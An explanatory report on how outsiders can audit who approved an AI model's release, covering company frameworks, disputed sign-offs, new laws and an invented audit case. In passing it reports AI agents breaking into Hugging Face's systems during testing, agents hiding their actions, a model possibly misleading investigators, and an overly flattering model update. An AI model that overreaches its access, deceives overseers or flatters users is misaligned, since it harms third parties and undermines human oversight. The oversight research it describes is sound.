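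OpenAI did not name the advisory group's members in the framework, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* pointed out in 2025, so an outsider can't tell whom to interview. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage. The advisory group still needs a report on each model's capabilities, so an auditor should ask who now writes it and who manages that person.

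The board's Safety and Security Committee is a more independent check. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left it in 2024. According to the OpenAI Foundation, its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and it oversees safety across the company. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a release. But the framework doesn't require the committee to approve a release beforehand, so if the committee said nothing about one, it may simply not have been asked.

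Anthropic requires two people to decide on a release, which offers some protection, though its policy doesn't explain what happens if they disagree. In 2024 the company appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. He had a large stake in the company's success. The officer approves releases and also receives complaints that the company has broken its policy. To limit this conflict, Anthropic lets staff complain to an executive who doesn't report to the officer, or to a board member if the complaint is about the officer. It reports all such complaints to the board every quarter, substantiated or not. An auditor should ask for those quarterly updates early.

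Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, suggested requiring board approval for any model above a certain level of capability. They thought this would be a small burden and make the company more accountable. Anthropic's policy still requires board approval only when the company relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the risk from rivals' models.

In August 2026, Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind, which builds the models, to its global affairs department. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported fears that the team would lose access and independence. The move could free reviewers from managers who want to launch a model. But global affairs handles Google's relations with governments, so it has its own reasons to prefer favorable safety reviews.

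### The judgement before the sign-off

The decision about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold may matter more than the release decision, because it comes first and determines how much more the company has to do. If OpenAI's advisory group concludes that a model falls short of the level the company calls High, it can recommend no further action, and nobody then needs to write a new report on the model's safeguards. A manager could therefore make the launch easier by persuading testers to rate a model slightly lower, and the sparse records would still appear to follow procedure.

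Anthropic has acknowledged a version of this problem. Under its earlier policy, crossing a threshold could have triggered very expensive protections or even a pause in development, which gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed it. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting the policy in February 2026. The rewrite removed the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund came to view the change fairly favourably because they preferred honesty about constraints to promises the company wouldn't keep, but noted that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work.

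Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) conceded on its policy's update page that ruling out a crossing required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. An auditor checking a judgement like this for pressure would want each assessor's view from before any discussion with managers.

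In 2024 Anthropic also reported that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal, then doubled the interval between evaluations to six months, partly to avoid rushing them. The change may well have been sensible, but an auditor who applied the new interval to the earlier round would not see that it was late.

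### Models used only inside the company

A model can do harm before any customer sees it, because companies use their newest models for their own research. OpenAI's framework covers agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) even if only staff use them, provided they substantially extend what AI can do. The advisory group settles doubtful cases. The company's newer governance framework only covers internal use "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

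Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. The model may already have been in use for some time before that determination. If no earlier Risk Report covered the model, a later one must review how Anthropic reached the decision to use it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on the review process before internal use, which is a good place to look for the names of approvers.

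In November 2026 Anthropic added a rule that an auditor could check with computer logs. The company will wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that safety work can begin as soon as Anthropic approves a model for internal use. An auditor could compare the date training ended with the date of the first research job that used the model, then ask who allowed any exception.

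### The safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft

The best-known disputes over AI approvals concern the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body that OpenAI and Microsoft, then OpenAI's main investor, used to review powerful models before release.

In June 2024 The New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. The report was based on what Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had heard at the company. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used the model, then looked again and confirmed that some had, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. If the denial was an honest mistake, Microsoft could not easily tell from its own records which model it had tested on the public.

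In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, Keach Hagey reports that Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. This is a journalist's account, and Altman may have misunderstood the status of the other two. An auditor could settle most of the dispute by obtaining the three approvals or confirming that two don't exist.

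Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath about a later model in a video deposition. Jurors saw it in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said Altman had told her the legal department had decided the model didn't need to go to the safety board. She then asked the company's top lawyer, whose account differed, and she said that as far as she knew, Altman's statement was untrue.

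Murati took part in both conversations, so her testimony is stronger evidence than office talk. It is still one person's memory of events several years earlier, and Altman could have misunderstood the lawyer. Any written advice from the lawyer would be better evidence than their memories. The trial was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, so the jury did not have to decide who was right about the safety board.

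Hagey's book contains a similar story about GPT-4 Turbo, but an investigator shouldn't count it as separate confirmation. The story came from material that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, compiled for the directors before they briefly dismissed Altman in 2023. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said much of his material came from Murati and that he had not checked some of her claims with the other people involved.

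OpenAI has said publicly that Altman's dismissal had nothing to do with product safety. In March 2024 it announced that a law firm, WilmerHale, had reviewed the affair and attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors. That finding gives the firm's view of why the directors acted, but it doesn't establish what Altman told Murati.

### Testing GPT-4o in a week

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a May launch date. The paper's anonymous sources said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of its preparedness team told the paper that the tests had been adequate but that the company was rethinking how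 it ran them.

Both accounts could be true, since a team can finish all its tests in a week and still feel that nobody would have welcomed a bad result. An auditor would look for a test plan written before the company set the launch date and compare it with the tests staff completed. OpenAI published its safety document for GPT-4o in August, about three months after the launch, so outsiders could not make even a rough comparison at the time.

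Google drew similar complaints in 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a safety report several weeks later. Sixty British politicians later accused it of breaking commitments it had made in 2024. Google said it was honouring its commitments and had tested the model rigorously. The edit history of the internal version of the report would probably show whether Google had finished the analysis before the release, which the publication date can't establish.

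### Objections that stopped a release, and one that didn't

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. In a frank account published the following month, OpenAI said that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. It released the update anyway because its standard tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it, and it later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI disclosed the objection and its reason for overruling it, but not who made the decision, and few companies would volunteer even this much about a release that had gone well.

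Two months earlier, Anthropic had delayed a model after an objection. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), a Spanish-language article based on Bloomberg's reporting, safety staff warned the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were hurrying to launch their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He postponed the release for nearly a week of further tests, a delay he called painful. The tests showed that the model was less capable than staff had feared.

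The episode shows that safety staff could reach the chief executive and hold up a launch when delay was expensive. It is weaker evidence of what he would have done if the tests had gone badly and the delay might have lasted months.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to a press report, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. If the rollout had already begun, somebody must have approved it, so OpenAI should have records of both the decision to release the model and the decision to stop. An auditor would want to know whether the researchers raised their concerns before the release was approved and, if so, who answered them.

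Two days later, Google gave only a limited group access to its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed training its next one by six weeks. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the training delay.

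Delays like these are some evidence against overwhelming commercial pressure, but they don't always hurt the company as much as they appear to. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of its announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Other news may have moved the price, and the company did lose time to close competitors. Still, an auditor shouldn't assume that every delay is a sacrifice, or that a company willing to announce one would also listen to an objection unknown outside the company.

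An approval can also rest on a mistake that nobody noticed. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 report that an internal setting had switched off its biological weapons filters for 11 months on platforms where contractors rated its models' answers. The setting also stopped the filters from logging alerts. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that the lapse affected about 50,000 contractors and 133 million exchanges.

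The exchanges had survived, so Anthropic had one of its models search them again. It flagged 1,197, and all but 62 came from the company's own staff or from deliberate tests of the filters. Human reviewers found no clearly worrying misuse in those 62. Anthropic nevertheless raised its estimate of chemical and biological weapons risk from very low to low but not negligible. Anyone who approved a model assuming that the filters worked everywhere was wrong, but there is no sign that anyone pressured them.

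### What the law requires companies to disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives outsiders the most documents. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. They have 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They also send that office regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but the public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. If a company redacts a published document, it must describe the redaction and keep the full text for five years.

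SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general. A tester whose manager told her to skip a test that the company's framework promised would have a good case, because breaking the framework breaks the law. A sales manager who overheard the conversation would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

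New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires similar frameworks and gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It adds no whistleblower protection, so employees must rely on the state's general labour law.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a record of the decision. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models, normally before release. In it, they must justify accepting the risks and describe how they decided to proceed, including whether outsiders' advice played a part. They must also keep track of key safety decisions and hold certain documents for at least 10 years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. OpenAI has given the board of its Irish subsidiary oversight of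 these risks in the EU, so an investigator should ask for that board's minutes too.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Infosecurity Magazine, each company is to have four layers: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes problems. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

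The White House announced dates on December 3, according to the broadcaster CNA. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January. Auditors could therefore start work a month before the companies have agreed on the minimum standards.

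The National Law Review points out that the accord contains no rules on auditors' qualifications or independence, no requirement to publish their reports and no penalties. The company will normally choose and pay its own auditor. The auditor checks whether controls work, which needn't include asking who approved a particular model. The January standards could fix this without much extra work by requiring a short record of each release, with the signer's name, the time and any unresolved objections.

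| Source | Who signed? | When? | Over what objection? | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 model reports | Not required | Release date, but not necessarily the decision date | Not required | The public |
| SB 53 whistleblowers | If the witness knows | If the witness knows | Often the reason for the complaint | The attorney general and certain other authorities |
| RAISE Act | Not required | Dates of incidents only | Not required | State officials; the public sees the framework |
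| EU code | Possibly, in the account of how the company decided | Probably | Only if the company includes it | Mainly the AI Office |
| White House accord | Only if the auditor asks | Only if the auditor asks | Only if the auditor asks | The company, its auditor and its board committee |

Amodei has proposed laws that would go further by placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's, and letting regulators stop a model that fails safety requirements. An evaluator at the release meeting could record objections as people raised them, which none of the current arrangements guarantees.

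### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A court case could produce internal records that no published report contains. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

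If the case proceeds, the state can use discovery, in which each side demands documents and questions witnesses under oath. It could ask for the advisory group's recommendations, messages about the launch schedule and any warnings from staff, and question the person who made the final decision. That could reveal who signed off on the release, when they did so, and whether anyone objected.

The state can demand only material relevant to its claims. The break-in happened while OpenAI was testing its agents, so the relevant decision may be the one to run them internally. The company's frameworks only partly cover internal use. OpenAI can withhold confidential legal advice, and a judge may let it keep trade secrets from the public. If the two sides settle early, most of the records may never become public.

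## Auditing an AI release approval step by step

Most auditors of AI companies cannot subpoena records and see only what the company agrees to show them. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make clear how far readers can rely on an audit. The levels are based on how much the auditor sees and how much they have to take on trust.

### Four levels of access

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
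|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | The model's answers, with safety filters on or off; an organisation chart; written statements; a few key staff | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of test logs; records of decisions; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
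| 3, high | The whole model; any decision; any relevant employee; internal messages about safety, continuously | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and short-notice inspections | Very little, such as the strength of well-studied encryption | Several million dollars a year |

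A level 1 audit usually takes a few weeks. It can show that a model will write working attack code, or that the company's documents plainly contradict its policy, but not that staff ignore those documents. At level 2, the auditor spends months repeating some of the company's tests, checking that customers use the same model the auditor examined, and asking staff how they make decisions in practice. This can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results. Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable in January 2026 and expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-2026.

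Brundage and colleagues did not think audits at levels 3 and 4 were feasible yet. At level 3, the auditor must be able to tell whether the company has secretly trained a large model. This requires an account of the company's computing power and cryptographic proof of what each training run did, which are technically hard to do well. Level 4 also requires ways to detect tampering with the chips themselves. Secure systems that let auditors test a model without exposing its secrets had so far worked only in trials on small models, not in normal use. Brundage and colleagues guessed that level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if companies and funders started investing heavily soon.

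A level 1 audit can partly establish whether the model passed its tests, and a level 2 audit can do so fairly well. Checking whether the approval was pressured requires at least level 2, because a level 1 auditor sees few records of decisions and talks to staff mainly about who reports to whom. Even level 2 may not be enough, because a manager who pressures a tester will usually hide it, and a level 2 auditor assumes that nobody is deceiving them in this way.

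The auditor therefore needs level 3's access to people and messages but not its technical verification, because finding out who phoned a tester doesn't require proof that the company has no secret models. Nothing technical prevents a company from granting that access for one release and a few weeks of messages.

If the company refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse inference. Financial auditors can also take the milder step of stating that they could not get enough evidence to give an opinion.

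### An invented release

Larkfield AI and its model, Heron, are invented. Larkfield's safety framework requires extra safeguards before release for any model that solves at least half of 120 hacking tasks. Heron's approval file contains one page of results, with a score of 49%, and the chief executive's signature, dated May 20. Larkfield released the model on May 26. In September, it gave an auditor access to staff, messages and test logs.

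The auditor first gets version 4 of Larkfield's framework, which was in force in May and set the threshold at 50%. Larkfield's website has version 5, published in June, which sets it at 60%.

The auditor next establishes which model the testers examined and which one customers received, because a product name can cover several versions. The simplest way is to compare hashes, short codes computed from a model's files that change if anyone alters the files. An auditor without the files can compare the models' answers instead. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used a statistical method from exam design to detect when a different model had replaced the original behind the same interface. At Larkfield, the hashes differ because the testers examined version 7 and customers received version 9.

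The auditor then finds the dates of the results, any changes to the threshold, the launch announcement and the signature. On May 11, Version 7 solved 66 of the 120 tasks (55%). Three days later, the testers deleted 20 tasks as faulty, which left 49 solved out of 100. Several other details look suspicious, but some are harmless.

| Finding | Why it looks bad | What more checking shows |
|---|---|---|
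| On May 4 a salesperson promised a customer the model by May 26 | Larkfield chose the date before it had results | Still ambiguous: this gives a motive for pressure, but most launches have a date in advance |
| On May 13 the head of product proposed raising the threshold to 60% | Heron had scored 55% two days earlier | Still ambiguous: results can reveal that a threshold is too low, but he cited no new evidence about danger |
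| Someone saved the final safety memo five hours after the signature | The chief executive may not have read it | Probably innocent: that morning's draft has the same conclusions, and the chief executive emailed comments on it |
| Larkfield did not test version 9 | Its danger was unknown | Still ambiguous: the framework exempts minor changes, but nobody recorded why these were minor |
| On May 12 an administrator cut the storage time for launch messages from 90 days to 30 | This was the day after the results | Probably innocent: the same change covered 212 channels and followed a request from April |

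The launch messages are gone, but the old setting would also have deleted them by September. An auditor who wants such messages needs the company to start preserving them before the release.

### The deleted tasks

Heron had solved 17 of the 20 deleted tasks. If the testers had chosen 20 tasks without regard to the results, they would have picked about 11 solved ones on average, and 17 or more only about once in 400 tries. This practically rules out chance, but the testers may still have deleted the tasks honestly, because they were faulty. A faulty task may give away its own answer, so models may solve faulty tasks more often than sound ones.

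The bug tracker helps because a tester had reported six of the 20 tasks in March, before anyone had seen Heron's results. Heron solved five of those six, so deleting only them would have left it with 61 out of 114, or 54%. The 14 later deletions therefore brought its score below the threshold.

The auditor gives all 120 tasks to two outside specialists, without the results or the list of deletions, and asks which are faulty. They pick 13, nine that Larkfield deleted and four that it kept. Heron had solved eight of the nine and none of the four. Without the 13 tasks, Heron would have scored 58 out of 107, again 54%.

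Larkfield's testers had apparently searched for faults mainly among the tasks Heron solved. The lead tester confirms this and says the head of product asked her to. He replies, correctly, that a leaked answer makes a model look more dangerous than it is. But nobody at Larkfield looked for impossible tasks, which make a model look safer than it is. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cites an estimate by the developers of ExploitGym, a real hacking test, that roughly 30–40% of its targets are impossible to attack in the intended way.

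### Objections, interviews and repeat tests

The auditor collects every objection from the bug tracker, emails and meeting notes, and finds nine. Six have answers that address the point, and two have no answer. The ninth came from a tester who objected to the deletions, then withdrew her objection on May 18, an hour after a call with the head of product.

The auditor interviews all seven testers separately, without managers present. The one who withdrew says the head of product showed her three tasks with leaked answers, which she found convincing. She says he also mentioned that the team's bonus depended on a May release. He denies mentioning the bonus. Two other testers, asked only what he had said about the launch, say he brought up the bonus that week.

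Unless the three have discussed their accounts with each other, this is good evidence that he tried to put undue pressure on a tester. It doesn't show that the attempt worked, since she had also seen real evidence. It also doesn't show that the chief executive knew about the attempt.

The auditor also reruns 40 randomly chosen tasks on version 7. The results match Larkfield's log for 38 of them, and the other two differ in opposite directions. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so this suggests that the testers recorded the results honestly.

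Software can run and score these tasks cheaply, so the auditor runs all 120 on version 9. It solves 70, including 53 of the 100 that Larkfield kept. The released model therefore crossed the threshold even on the reduced test, and Larkfield should have added safeguards. This is the most serious safety finding in the audit, but it is weak evidence of pressure because nobody at Larkfield knew version 9's score. The auditor would still ask whether anyone had suggested testing it.

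### Reviews of companies' risk reports

Outside reviews in 2025 and 2026 mostly examined models, or a company's arguments about its models, rather than the decision to release them. METR wrote several about Anthropic. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the company's argument that two Claude models were very unlikely to take actions that would contribute to a catastrophe.

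Anthropic made a similar case for Claude Opus 4.6 and revised it during METR's review. METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists the dropped objections, so readers who suspect that Anthropic talked METR into dropping them can check each one against the revised report.

METR came closest to testing for pressure in its review of Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The claim was based mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Five people first chose a different answer. Anthropic sent those five direct messages and then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold.

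Anthropic had disclosed the five original answers and explained that those employees had been judging a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. However, METR (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. An auditor testing for pressure would want to read the full messages and talk privately with all five employees.

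Following up only the worrying answers can bias a survey even when nobody applies pressure. Some of the 11 people who answered "unlikely" may have misread the question too, but nobody checked with them. Larkfield's testers made a similar mistake when they looked for faults mainly among the tasks Heron had solved.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating research. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence.

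In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* accepted that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This kind of judgement can decide what safeguards a release needs, but the disagreement is not evidence of pressure, because honest experts can disagree about a vague threshold.

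### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI invited METR to investigate after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether it had responded well. The investigators therefore had no mandate to find out who had approved the test or whether anyone had objected.

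METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had influenced some of its drafting and editing choices, but it stood by its conclusions. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for restrictive terms. The reader wanted neutral investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board gets after a crash.

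The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. This would help explain why the agents misbehaved, but an inquiry into the approval would still need access to the company's messages and managers.

### Government tests and evaluators inside companies

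Government institutes in Britain and the US also test models for dangerous abilities and security flaws, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given them early access to some models for this purpose. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published results for GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network that had taken five months to build. The model broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

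An institute's test of a model can help an auditor because the institute has its own record of when it sent the results to the company. If the company received a worrying result before someone signed the approval, the approval file should contain a response to it. The test can't explain why the company released the model.

| Review | Access | Time | Control over the text | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
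| METR on Opus 4.6 and sabotage, March 2026 | Unredacted report, a draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | About a month | Anthropic could redact or veto | The company's argument |
| METR on Opus 4.6 and research, May 2026 | Survey questions, summaries of follow-ups, some internal monitoring results | About seven weeks | Anthropic could redact or veto | The company's argument |
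| METR at OpenAI, August 2026 | About 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, nine researchers | Six days on site | OpenAI could redact | The agents' behaviour |
| METR on research risks, November 2026 | A private version of the report, extensive internal data, staff | 11 weeks | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose that it had | The company's argument and a threshold |
| AI Security Institute, December 2026 | The model without its usual guards against cyberattacks | 12 attempts, typically about 15 hours each | The institute published its own results | The model |

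The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 11-week figure and describes the wider investigation behind the November review. METR's October review of another part of the same report was much lighter because Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the company's internal version.

Access has since improved at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 the company gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems much like that of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without approval, apart from limited redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that the company encourages staff to share information with the team. The same article describes two lower tiers of outside evaluators, and those in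 the bottom tier still need permission to publish.

This is nearly the access to people that an inquiry into pressure needs. But one permitted redaction, for confidential legal advice, could be a problem. The dispute over Mira Murati's testimony was about whether OpenAI's lawyers had said a model could skip its safety board. In a similar case at Anthropic, METR might learn what the lawyers had said but be unable to publish it.

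Anthropic has also named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that evaluators have argued against such ties in an open letter.

### Secrets, frequent updates and few comparisons

Companies have good reasons to keep some information from auditors, such as how they train their models and protect them from theft. Brundage and colleagues suggest using a "clean team", as companies do in mergers. This is a small group that sees the secrets but stays out of decisions where it could misuse them. Auditors can also work on company premises, using the company's computers.

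Secrecy can still limit what readers learn. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version. An inquiry into pressure should face fewer restrictions, because most of its evidence is dates, names and conversations. If a company withholds something like the date of a signature as a trade secret, it should have to explain why.

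Frequent model updates are a bigger problem for tests than for an inquiry into pressure. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each audit to list the conditions that would make it out of date. A finding that a manager pressured a tester in May is still true after the model changes in June. But a company that updates its model every week won't run a full approval for each update. Somebody decides which updates are too small to need one, and a manager can pressure that person too.

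A company may also have released only half a dozen models under one framework, too few to show what a normal approval looks like. The auditor can instead make comparisons within a single release, by asking whether staff checked welcome results as carefully as unwelcome ones. If they repeated four of the five tests that the model failed and none of the 30 it passed, the auditor should ask who ordered the repeats.

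### Using AI to search and judge the records

A large release can leave hundreds of thousands of messages, and auditors will want to use AI to read them. At OpenAI, METR's investigators faced more than 1,000 extremely long agent records. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis and thought the work would have been impossible in the available time without it.

The AI agents' results were often unreliable. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which led them to play down its deception. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators. An auditor should preferably use another company's model, or at least have such a model check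 a sample of the work.

Even a good search can miss a crucial message. Suppose an AI system marks 1,500 of 200,000 messages as relevant. The auditor reads 600 of the rest, chosen at random, and finds nothing relevant. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to one in 200 of the unread messages, or nearly 1,000, could still be relevant. It is safer for a person to read everything the few key people wrote between the test results and the signature, a period of nine days at Larkfield.

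AI is even less trustworthy at judging whether an objection was answered well. The closest evidence is from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Random guessing would score 60% or more about one time in 25.

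General ability did not seem to help. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

The test may underrate both people and models. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about 10 minutes on each proposal, and thought the best model had done little reasoning and had no web search. Choosing between research proposals is also a different task from checking an answer against an objection. Still, a model should not decide on its own that an objection was unfounded.

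Before any discussion, the researchers' preferences matched only 53% of the time. After they talked in pairs, the figure was 68%, counting only strong preferences. Baig and colleagues found that some disagreements arose because one person had misread the proposal. Two human auditors should therefore judge each objection independently, record their views and then discuss them.

### Whether audits will become box-ticking

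Many supporters of AI audits worry that the audits will turn into paperwork. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage warned of auditors "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit. The White House accord's year-end deadline for hiring auditors could encourage such hurried work. Brundage also considers the one existing standard for outside AI evaluations, which his colleagues helped write, a "bronze standard" that needs a more detailed successor.

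Larkfield would have passed a simple checklist because it had a framework, a test, a score below the threshold and a signature from the right person. An auditor who checked only those four things would have missed the deleted tasks, the untested version and the call about the bonus.

Defenders of auditing can point out that METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate while Anthropic could still veto the review, and that the company agreed to correct its account of the survey. As safeguards, Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors choose their own tests and widen an audit when they find something odd, and that other organisations check the quality of the auditors' work.

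METR's record is encouraging, but METR is a non-profit that takes no payment for these reviews, and the company it reviewed volunteered for them. The record is therefore a poor guide to how a paid firm would behave with a deadline and a reluctant client. The safeguards could help if companies accept them. A simple addition would be for the auditor to pick three objections at random from each release and trace each one to its outcome, so that staff could not know in advance which three to tidy up.

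Even a routine checklist would help a later investigator. If it had required Larkfield to keep its launch messages for two years and record why version 9 needed no new tests, the auditor who arrived in September would have had many more records to examine.

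## Reporting the finding and deciding what happens to the approval

The auditor of Larkfield, an invented company, has two findings to report. The model that customers received crossed the company's danger threshold without the required safeguards, and a manager probably tried to pressure a tester. The first finding requires quick action on the model, and the second could end the manager's career. Merging them into "Larkfield released a dangerous model under commercial pressure" would overstate both. Crossing the threshold only means that the model needed extra safeguards, and nobody has established that the manager's call changed the decision.

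### Wording each finding

An allegation of pressure usually contains several claims, and the evidence tends to get weaker from one to the next. The auditor can avoid overstatement by wording each claim separately.

| Claim | Evidence at Larkfield | Wording it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The head of product linked the team's bonus to a May release | The tester's account; two colleagues recall him raising the bonus that week; he denies mentioning it to her | "He probably told her this" |
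| He wanted her to drop her objection | He called her while it was open | "He probably meant to influence her" |
| His remark worked | She withdrew within an hour, but he had also shown her real faults in the tests | "We could not determine why she withdrew" |
| The chief executive knew | No witness or document suggests it; the launch messages no longer exist | "We found no sign of this, but the messages most likely to show it are gone" |

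The report should define "probably", for example as "more likely than not". Vague phrases like "raises questions about" or "is linked to" are worse than "probably", because readers take them as an accusation but the accused person has nothing definite to answer.

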